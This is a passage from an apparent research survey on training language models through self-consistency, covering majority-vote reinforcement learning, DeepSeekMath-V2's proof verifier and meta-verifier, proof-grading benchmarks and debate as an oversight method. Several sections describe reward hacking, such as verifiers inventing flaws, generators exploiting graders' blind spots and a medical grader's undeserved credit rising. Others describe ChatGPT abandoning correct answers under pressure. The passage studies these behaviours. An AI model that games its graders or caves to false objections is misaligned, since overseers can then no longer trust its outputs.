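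In one case, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the model has to decide who is giving. It explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, but it chooses the Sikh guest. The program then asks whether donating items implies giving items, and whether donating items is giving. The consistent replies are "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The model can hardly give both, because its explanation already conflicts with its answer.

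Human evaluators gave top marks to 45.0% of the best version's questions (18 of 40) and to 38.3% of those a language model wrote unaided (23 of 60). Both figures come from only 20 starting questions. The evaluators judged whether a question could reveal a contradiction, not how many errors it found. Neither Villa and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues trained a model on what the questions revealed.

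### Which statement to give up

Training on contradictions requires deciding which statement to change. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that a regular octahedron "has eight faces", 0.8 to "it has eight corners" and 0.7 to "its faces are triangles". Any two of these could be true of the same convex solid, but not all three. Eight triangles have 24 sides in total, and two triangles share each edge of the solid, so there are 12 edges. In any convex solid, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, so a solid with 12 edges and eight faces has six corners.

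If the three statements are independent, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 to all three being true. The contradiction rules this out, and the other combinations have a total probability of 0.496.

| Statements given up | Probability before | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular faces (true) | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 | 44% |
| Eight corners (false) | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126 | 25% |
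| Eight faces (true) | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 | 11% |
| Two or all three | 0.098 | 20% |

The most probable repair removes a true statement and keeps the false one. The two remaining statements fit a pyramid with a seven-sided base, so no contradiction remains. A more cautious learner would keep every consistent combination of the statements and only adjust its confidence. The probability of eight corners would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, but the probability of triangular faces would fall further, from 0.70 to 0.40. Resolving a contradiction therefore works only if the model tends to be more confident in its true beliefs than in its false ones.

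Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, rely on exactly this. Their method starts from a seed statement, which the model can write itself. The model then writes further statements that follow from the seed or contradict it, and estimates how probable each one is. If $r_j$ is a statement and $t_j$ is 1 for true and 0 for false, the method chooses the labels

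$$T^*=\arg\max_T\; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j\mid r_j)$$

where $c(T)$ is 1 if the labels respect every implication and contradiction, and 0 otherwise. The last step fine-tunes the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it also learns to answer "False" to those labelled false.

Suppose the seed is "an octahedron has eight corners", which the model assigns a 0.6 probability of being true, and the model also writes "an octahedron has six corners", which it assigns 0.7. Keeping the seed and rejecting the other statement scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while doing the reverse scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The method therefore drops the seed and trains the model on the second statement, which is correct. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would train the model on the false statement.

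The team tested Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things.

| Training | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|
| None (four labelled examples in the prompt) | 71.7% |
| 20 labelled claims | 77.2% |
| The model's own seed statements | 80.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| The same, with the consistency step | 83.5% |

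The model gained 11.8 points without any new outside facts. But training only on its own seed statements gained 8.3 points, and in the team's own test this simpler version was not significantly worse than the best one. The evidence for the consistency step is clearer, since adding the generated statements without that step gave a lower score than using the seeds alone.

A second test used pairs of claims that cannot both be true, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The untrained model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs, the fully trained model in 19.2%, and a model trained only on seeds and contradictions in 12.0%. Although this last model accepted both claims least often, it labelled slightly fewer pairs correctly than the fully trained one (47.6% compared with 49.6%).

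Akyürek and colleagues also prove that accuracy on a new question improves under two conditions. The answer to the seed question must be right with probability at least $p^*$, and seeing a correct seed answer must multiply the chance of answering the new question correctly by at least $1/p^*$ on average. If $p^*$ is 0.8, a correct seed answer must raise a 50% chance to at least 62.5%. The proof leaves out the consistency step, so it explains why a model might learn from its own related statements, but not why resolving contradictions helps.

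If a seed statement is trusted, its label stays fixed at "true" and any statement that contradicts it is rejected, so there is no need to choose between them. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", a model correctly answered reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is, only 2.2% of the time. Training on the implications as well raised this to 48.3%. The right answers here came from outside the model, and consistency only extended them to related questions.

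### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across a whole set of claims. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims, such as a number of proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, and searches for the set of "True" and "False" labels $D$ with the highest score

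$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ its label, and $\alpha$ a weight. The sum is high when the model can guess each label from all the others, which it can do if the labels follow a pattern it recognises, such as mathematical correctness. Labelling every claim "True" would also make the labels easy to guess, so the second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "True".

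There are too many possible labellings to check them all, so the search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the new labels if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps them with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ drops as the search goes on. This lets the search escape from a poor start but makes it less likely to accept a lower score later. Finally, the model trains on the labels.

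With Llama 3 models, these labels worked as well as the true ones on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on judging GSM8K solutions. They worked better than crowdworkers' labels for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The method was 80% accurate at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the same as with true labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

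Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies with such labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from Claude 4 Opus's reward model, so they measure agreement with that model rather than directly with people.

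ICM can find only patterns that the model already associates with the task. To show this, the team invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no reason to connect poem quality with the sun, and ICM did no better than chance.

Labels can also support one another without being right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares ICM's score with the joint probability of all the labels, in which each label depends only on those before it. If two labels always match and each is "True" half the time, the joint probability that both are "True" is one half. In ICM's score, each label has probability one given the other, so the pair receives no penalty. The score is therefore too high for sets of labels that merely predict one another, and the contradiction count does not correct this if the labels break no logical rule.

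### Disagreement with the majority as an error

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question many times. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples perhaps 64 solutions and treats the most common final answer as correct. Each rollout that agrees with it gets a reward of 1, every other rollout gets 0, and GRPO updates the model using these rewards. The model trains on the same problems it has to solve, without being given their answers.

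Training on the most common answer can help even when most rollouts are wrong. If 40% of them reach the correct answer, 408, while 25% reach 398 and the rest scatter, the vote is right and training moves the model towards it. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6% to 63.7%. The Llama gain is better evidence because Qwen models had memorised many of these problems.

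Yu and colleagues found that very common answers were mostly right and very rare ones mostly wrong, while answers of middling frequency could be either. Standard GRPO makes this problem worse by giving the highest scores to the weakest majorities. When a share $p$ of the rollouts agrees with the vote, each of those rollouts gets a score of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 0.58 if 48 of 64 agree but 2.65 if only 8 do. Large scores for rare successes make sense when there is an answer key, because those answers are certainly correct, but a small winning group in a vote suggests that the model is guessing.

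Removing this scaling raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.6% and on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 75.0%. The full method uses fixed scores of +1 and −1, avoids answers of middling frequency, and finally fine-tunes the model on solutions that agree with a new vote. Compared with TTRL, it raised the average score on three tests from 45.9% to 52.9% for Qwen and from 35.3% to 39.8% for Llama.

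When the majority vote is unreliable, penalising answers that disagree with it may be safer than rewarding answers that agree. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *TTPO* that Qwen3-1.7B's majority answer was wrong on about 85% of the AIME 2026 problems, but that about 79% of the rollouts that disagreed with a wrong majority were also wrong. They conclude that penalising disagreement is usually justified whether or not the majority is right.

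Penalizing rollouts that disagree with the majority can favour a wrong majority answer even when most of the penalized rollouts are wrong. Suppose the wrong majority answer, 398, has a probability of 0.3, the right answer has 0.2, and other mistakes share the remaining 0.5. Then 71% of the disagreeing rollouts are wrong, but the penalties also fall on every correct rollout and on none that ends in 398. If we treat each answer as a single token, as in the earlier calculations for penalty-only training, the average push is +0.21 on 398 and −0.06 on the right answer. Rewarding the rollouts that end in 398 would give the same averages.

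TTPO nevertheless raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score over three competitions from 38.0% to 45.2%, compared with 40.2% for TTRL. The simplified calculation does not describe TTPO fully, because it penalises only the half of the tokens in each failed rollout that are rated most likely to be at fault. TTPO also trains the model on rollouts that agree with the majority, making the model's predictions without "thinking" more like those it makes with thinking switched on and the majority answer provided. On AIME 2026, this distillation alone raised the score from 37.8% to 46.7%, and the penalties added 2.2 points. The scores are the best from several stages of training, and picking the best stage required the true answers.

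### When the mistakes agree

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traced how majority voting can teach a model to repeat a wrong answer. Scores rose, then fell sharply, and the votes had been growing less accurate for some time before the fall. Each wrong vote made its answer more common, so the next vote was more likely to choose it too. The experimenters stabilised training by removing the wrong votes, but they needed the correct answers to identify them. *RESTRAIN* (2025) tries to slow the process without correct answers by giving some weight to minority answers, penalising rollouts in which the model has little confidence, and giving less weight to problems on which its answers vary widely.

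Some wrong votes do no lasting harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in votes share a component across whole batches of problems. Errors that push the weights in unrelated directions should largely cancel, while a misconception that affects many problems would push them the same way each time.

Labels can also be consistent with each other but track the wrong property. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods on data with a second, more conspicuous pattern. One dataset contained political claims that were true or false and leaned left or right. Most methods sorted the claims by political leaning even when prompted to sort them by truth. In another test, the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the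 solutions, which could also draw the labels away from correctness.

The team used a method related to ICM that needs less compute. It labels examples, puts those labels in the prompt, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's, but ICM might have done better or worse here. Other tests used training data with nearly all examples correct, or questions without a definite answer. None of the methods was reliable on any of the three problems, and combining several helped only partly.

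One remedy is to compare a model with others that make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct generated eight solutions per problem and trained on up to two that matched the consensus of three models from other families. On mathematics, this produced most of the gain from using true answers, and clearly more than using agreement among the model's own solutions. But the other models bring in knowledge that the learner may lack, so the training signal no longer comes from the model's own contradictions. The method also fails on any misconception that the families share.

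### Checking a model's account of itself

Cohen and colleagues suggested training the examiner to ask better questions. The 2026 experiments closest to training on cross-examination mostly focus on the answers instead, and their questions are about the model's own behaviour.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) asks a model what it would do in a situation, puts it in that situation, and rewards it when its answer predicts its behaviour. Suppose a model says it would refuse a certain kind of request, then complies with one. Training can remove the contradiction by making the model refuse or by making it state a looser rule. Both changes earn the same reward, so the method can make a model predictable without making it better behaved.

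*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a separate role within the model, an observer, to answer questions about what the assistant did. It rewards answers that match the assistant's actual behaviour, so when the two conflict, the observer's answer counts as wrong and has to change.

The experimenters tested the observer on five kinds of evaluation that it had not trained on. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.907, compared with 0.864 after training the assistant to be honest and 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts.

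*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that judge whether a text complies with a set of rules. Such a judge may reach an overall verdict that contradicts its verdicts on the individual rules, so the training rewards overall verdicts that follow from the individual ones. To stop the judge from changing the individual verdicts to fit the overall one, the method keeps them close to the original model's, which may be wrong.

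By contrast, *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (2026) uses an answer key. The model questions its own solution and tries again, and the questioning earns a reward only if, according to the key, the first answer was wrong and the new one is right.

### Giving up a right answer

Cross-examination assumes that a model contradicts itself because one of its statements is wrong, but a model may also contradict itself because somebody objected. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and let it discuss them with a simulated user who held a wrong answer. The user was a second copy of ChatGPT with an invalid solution in its prompt.

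One conversation is about a problem in which four friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each. ChatGPT correctly works out that there are 56 slices, or 14 per person. The user objects that seven pizzas make 14 slices, so each person gets 4. ChatGPT apologises and accepts the new answer, although 14 slices shared among four people would be 3.5 each.

ChatGPT gave up its right answer on between 22% and more than 70% of questions, depending on the test. GPT-4 did so less often, but still on a considerable share. Each question came up in two conversations, one opened by the model and one by the user, and the higher figures count questions where ChatGPT yielded in either one. Uncertainty does not explain the result, because on GSM8K ChatGPT yielded on 41.6% of questions overall and still on 35% of those it had answered correctly in all nine further attempts.

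These figures are for models from 2023, but Gemini 1.5 Flash also gave up many right answers in Kumar and colleagues' 2024 experiment before they trained it further. Their training largely fixed this, but it relied on an answer key.

Without an answer key, a trainer could easily misread a withdrawn answer as an admitted error. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and, when challenged, withdraws 35% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it withdraws 28 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Penalising withdrawn answers would therefore penalise a right answer 70% of the time, even though the model withdraws wrong answers at a higher rate. Rewarding the model for never withdrawing an answer would avoid this, but it would also reward the model for keeping its wrong answers.

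Neutral questions such as "How many corners does an octahedron have?" reduce the problem because they don't suggest an answer or hint that the first one was wrong. A trainer could also put the same objection to a model that has answered "six" and to one that has answered "eight". If both withdraw their answers equally often, the withdrawals don't help the trainer tell which answer is right.

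## Grading proofs by their flaws

A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion in advance, so a bad proof can end with exactly the same line as a good one. An answer key therefore doesn't help, and training has to depend on finding gaps in the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A generator model writes proofs, and a verifier model lists the flaws in each proof and gives it a grade, which serves as the generator's reward. Neither model is given a reference proof.

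### Learning to grade

Consider the claim that $p^2-1$ is divisible by 24 for every prime $p$ greater than 3, and the following attempt to prove it:

> $p^2-1=(p-1)(p+1)$. Since $p$ is odd, both factors are even, so their product is divisible by 4. One of $p-1$, $p$ and $p+1$ is divisible by 3, and it is not $p$, so the product is also divisible by 3. Hence $p^2-1$ is divisible by 24.

The argument shows only that 12 divides the number. It omits the fact that one of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, which makes the product divisible by 8. Since the claim is true, testing it on examples would not expose the gap.

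DeepSeek's rubric gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has fatal errors or critical gaps. Suppose an expert gives this proof 0.5 because one extra line would repair it.

To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians graded a random sample. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any issues, and ends with its own grade $s'$. If the expert's grade is $s$, the verifier earns

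$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}},\qquad R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reply has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends on the grade but not on the issues the verifier lists. The verifier could output the false objection that $p$ might be a multiple of 3, omit the real gap, grade the proof 0.5 and still receive the full reward.

### A second check for invented flaws

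To close this loophole, experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The meta-verifier gives 0 if every alleged flaw is false and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if all of them are real, the wording is accurate and the grade fits the flaws. The verifier's reward then becomes

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

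For the flawed proof above, the second check changes the rewards as follows.

| Verifier's analysis | Reward without the second check | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap, grade 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the gap and invents another flaw, grade 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only invents a flaw, grade 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds nothing, grade 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row does not change because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only $R_{\text{score}}$ penalises missed flaws. This could make the verifier less likely to report minor flaws. Suppose a proof is perfect except for a possible minor gap, to which the verifier assigns probability $q$. Reporting the gap has an expected reward of $q$, while approving the proof has an expected reward of $0.5q+(1-q)$, so reporting gives a higher expected reward only if $q$ exceeds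 two thirds. Without the meta-verifier, the threshold would be one half. For a possible fatal flaw, the threshold is one half with or without the meta-verifier.

The team saw no such drawback in practice. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. But the quality scores came from the same meta-verifier used to reward the verifier during training, so a new review by experts would have been stronger evidence.

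### Rewarding the generator for grading itself

The generator starts from the verifier's weights. In early tests, when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore had it write a proof $Y$ followed by a self-analysis $Z$ with a grade $s'$, and rewarded both:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z)\,\big(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z\big),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

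Here $R_Y$ equals $s$, the verifier's grade for the proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ is the grade for the self-analysis. The table applies the formula to the divisibility proof, assuming the meta-verifier marks the gap as real whenever the generator reports it.

| What the generator writes | Reward if the verifier finds the gap | Reward if the verifier misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof, "no flaws" | 0.50 | 1.00 |
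| Flawed proof, gap admitted | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Repaired proof, "no flaws" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Admitting the gap raises the reward by 0.12 when the verifier finds the gap and lowers the reward by 0.12 when the verifier misses it. Repairing the proof raises the reward much more, but only if the verifier would have found the gap. The incentive to be candid therefore depends on how reliably the verifier finds gaps.

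GRPO trains the generator using only the verifier's grades, and the generator does not see the verifier's criticisms during this training. Training the verifier to explain its grades is meant to make them more trustworthy. The generator still has some practice in criticism, because it starts from the verifier's weights.

### Labelling proofs with less human work

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new graded examples to keep up. Having experts search every proof for errors is slow. Shao and colleagues first gave them lists of possible flaws from several runs of the verifier, then automated the procedure:

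1. The verifier analyses each new proof $n$ times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports flaws $m$ times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest grade that the proof received, that grade becomes the label. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the label is 1. The team discards all other proofs or sends them to experts.

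Repeating the analysis helps if the verifier finds a flaw only occasionally. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of finding the gap in the proof above, which stops at 12, at least one of eight analyses would find it 57% of the time, and at least one of 64 would find it 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier is bad at recognizing this kind of gap, every analysis may miss it and the flawed proof will enter the training data with a grade of 1.

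In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure. Human expertise still shaped the process through the rubric, the first graded proofs and the graded analyses. Before each new round, the team also fine-tuned a shared model on selected outputs from the previous one, so the training includes some imitation of the system's own successes.

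### Medals and the search behind them

DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote proofs for problems from three competitions, and experts graded them. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results reached gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90.

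These were the best proofs from a long search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest average grades, paired each with eight analyses, favouring those that reported flaws, and wrote one revision for each proof-analysis pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. If every revision also received 64 analyses, a problem that went through all the rounds required more than 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses. During this search the model does read the criticisms, but its weights no longer change.

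The paper does not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the verifier, so it is hard to tell how much this training contributed. On 91 easier problems, DeepSeekMath-V2's first attempts scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with it. The same verifier graded the model's proofs for 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, and the average grade rose substantially as the model reviewed and revised its proofs up to seven times.

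*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. DeepSeekMath-V2, listed without any search procedure, scored 57.9%, compared with 58.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 43.1% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The specialised model was therefore strong even without the long search.

Qu and colleagues also applied DeepSeek's test-time method of alternating proofs and checks to their own small model, QED-Nano, which has 4 billion parameters. Its score rose from 40.0% to 54.0% without any further training, but it generated 17 times as much text. The gain may be quite different for DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters.

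Fine-tuning QED-Nano to imitate 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, including wrong ones, raised its IMO-ProofBench score from 20.4% to 39.5%. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point there, but 11.6 points on another set, ProofBench. A smaller model supplied the reward by grading each proof against a marking scheme for that problem. One scheme awards four points for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it is periodic, so the grader, unlike DeepSeek's verifier, is given part of a valid solution.

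### Missed gaps and false alarms

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI verifiers on 888 proofs of university-level theorems. Models had written the proofs, and experts had judged them. The table shows results, in percent, for models available in July 2026. In the last column, a rejection counts only if its reasons also agree with the expert's analysis.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
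|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses this problem. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or harmless notation as a serious error. Most of the invalid proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning, although it rarely makes such errors in its own proofs. The benchmark keeps proofs on which repeated checks disagreed, so these rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs.

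Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier from a 35-billion-parameter model, using about 2,000 expert annotations. Their meta-verifier reads the expert's analysis of the proof, so it can penalise missed flaws as well as invented ones. The next table shows the verifier's results at successive stages of development on 94 proofs kept out of training. From the third row on, each step adds to the one before.

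| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Reward for the reasons as well | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| More annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons seems to help it reject bad proofs, but the set is so small that the 4.8-point gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. The balance of training examples mattered more. A verifier trained mostly on flawed proofs rejected too many correct ones, and adding 1,200 repaired proofs corrected this.

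The last step also indicates that repeated checks tend to miss the same flaws. A single check accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If eight checks were independent, all eight would accept a valid proof only 19% of the time, but they did so 79.4% of the time. A single check accepted 23% of invalid proofs and all eight accepted 15%, though almost none would pass eight independent checks. If DeepSeek's verifier behaves similarly, passing 64 checks is much weaker evidence that a proof is valid than passing 64 independent checks would be.

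Experts do not always agree about proofs either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models in the study matched this level of agreement. Planting errors also makes labelling easier, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. A verifier trained on automatically planted errors agreed better with experts. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead take their labels from agreement among several models and have people audit the labels.

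A second check can also reduce false alarms outside training. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a verifier that confirms flaws in a separate step on 21 proofs. The verifier found the fatal error in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. It rejected one of the other three because the proof relied on a convention that the problem had not stated. Verifiers without this step passed some of the invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones.

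### Proofs that please the grader

Training a generator against such a verifier may teach it to write proofs with flaws the verifier overlooks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) identifies two conditions for this under GRPO: the model must already produce the flaw sometimes, and the judge must reward it. In that experiment, which did not involve proofs, exotic tricks were too rare for the model to learn. The original model used any of the 14 types studied in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Skipped steps in proofs are much more common, and verifiers often accept them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which its verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The verifier was wrong about 13, including ten that it accepted even though they left out an important step.

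AI graders can also reward false proofs and penalize correct counterexamples. In one case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models invented algebraic facts to "prove" it, and nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. In another, models gave a correct counterexample to a false claim about spanning trees, and judges deducted marks because the problem had asked for a proof. A generator trained on such grades would learn to invent proofs of false statements when asked for them.

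*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can develop over a training run outside mathematics. It used a weak grader to train models to answer medical questions. According to stronger judges, the grader's rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Scores on an independent test peaked at step 200 and then declined, whereas models trained with a stronger grader kept improving until the end.

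For proofs, the evidence is more encouraging but thin. An experienced evaluator from Qu and colleagues' team read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs, agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades on most problems, and found no clear sign of reward hacking. However, Gemini graded only the final tests, and a different model set the reward during training, so this is weak evidence on whether QED-Nano learned to exploit its training grader. DeepSeek's approach partly defends against such exploitation by retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs. If at least some of the checks detect a new trick, it can become a labelled example.

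### Formal proof checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids most of these uncertainties. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step against the rules of logic. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a server used for such training reports whether the proof compiled, any error messages, and whether it contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing part. Lean would reject the proof about $p^2-1$, however persuasively it was worded, because divisibility by 4 and by 3 does not imply divisibility by 24. But Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement, so somebody must still make sure that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Lean may also reject a mathematically sound argument because a technical detail is missing.

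A reliable error message may not show the model how to repair the proof. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) tracked three models on 672 Putnam problems, with eight attempts at each. After a failed check with an error message, only 3.4% to 6.6% of their next edits produced a complete proof. Lean can report that 24 does not follow from what the proof has established, but the model still has to find the missing fact about consecutive even numbers.

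*LeanPRM* (2026) uses the formal checker Lean to train verifiers for ordinary mathematical prose. Lean labelled every step in 10,634 natural-language proofs, and verifiers trained on these labels beat ones trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. The human labels were for different texts, so some of the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from the labels themselves. The flawed examples contained only Claude's mistakes, so the verifiers may be worse at catching errors that other models make.

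## Debate training before a weaker judge

DeepSeek retrained its verifier on the generator's latest proofs to catch new kinds of mistakes. A trainer can also leave the judge unchanged and train an opponent that is rewarded for persuading the judge not to approve a solution. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such training for questions that a human judge could not answer alone.

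### The rules of the game

Two agents see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks as the winner the agent that said more useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by self-play, competing against copies of the same model. After training, the user can take an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

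Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a false answer usually loses to an opponent that exposes it, and the best strategy is to tell the truth. They think the claim should be tested for each kind of task.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Beaches, seasons and many other considerations never come up, because each agent picks its strongest objection. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was enough to beat her first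 answer.

A debate can be short even when a full justification would be very long. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000. The right number is 168, but Alice says 169. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes up to 1,000. Alice must also say how many of the primes are below 500, and she correctly says 95. That leaves 74 for the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice splits her count for it in the same way. After about ten halvings, they disagree only about whether one number is prime, which the judge can test.

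Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. Let $H$ be the judge, a fast algorithm that returns 1 for "true". Judging a question $q$ directly gives $H(q)$, which covers only what the judge can work out alone. If Alice may supply an argument $x$, the judge can approve every claim for which a convincing $x$ exists. With a reply $y$ from Bob, Alice wins if

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

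so she needs an argument that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes players that always find the best move.

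The paper's one completed experiment used images. A judge trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then argued for different digits by revealing three pixels each. The player with the true digit won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick the most convincing of nine false digits. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

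The players were search programs, and neither could lie about a pixel. A language model can misquote a solution.

### Cross-examination and arguments that nobody can refute

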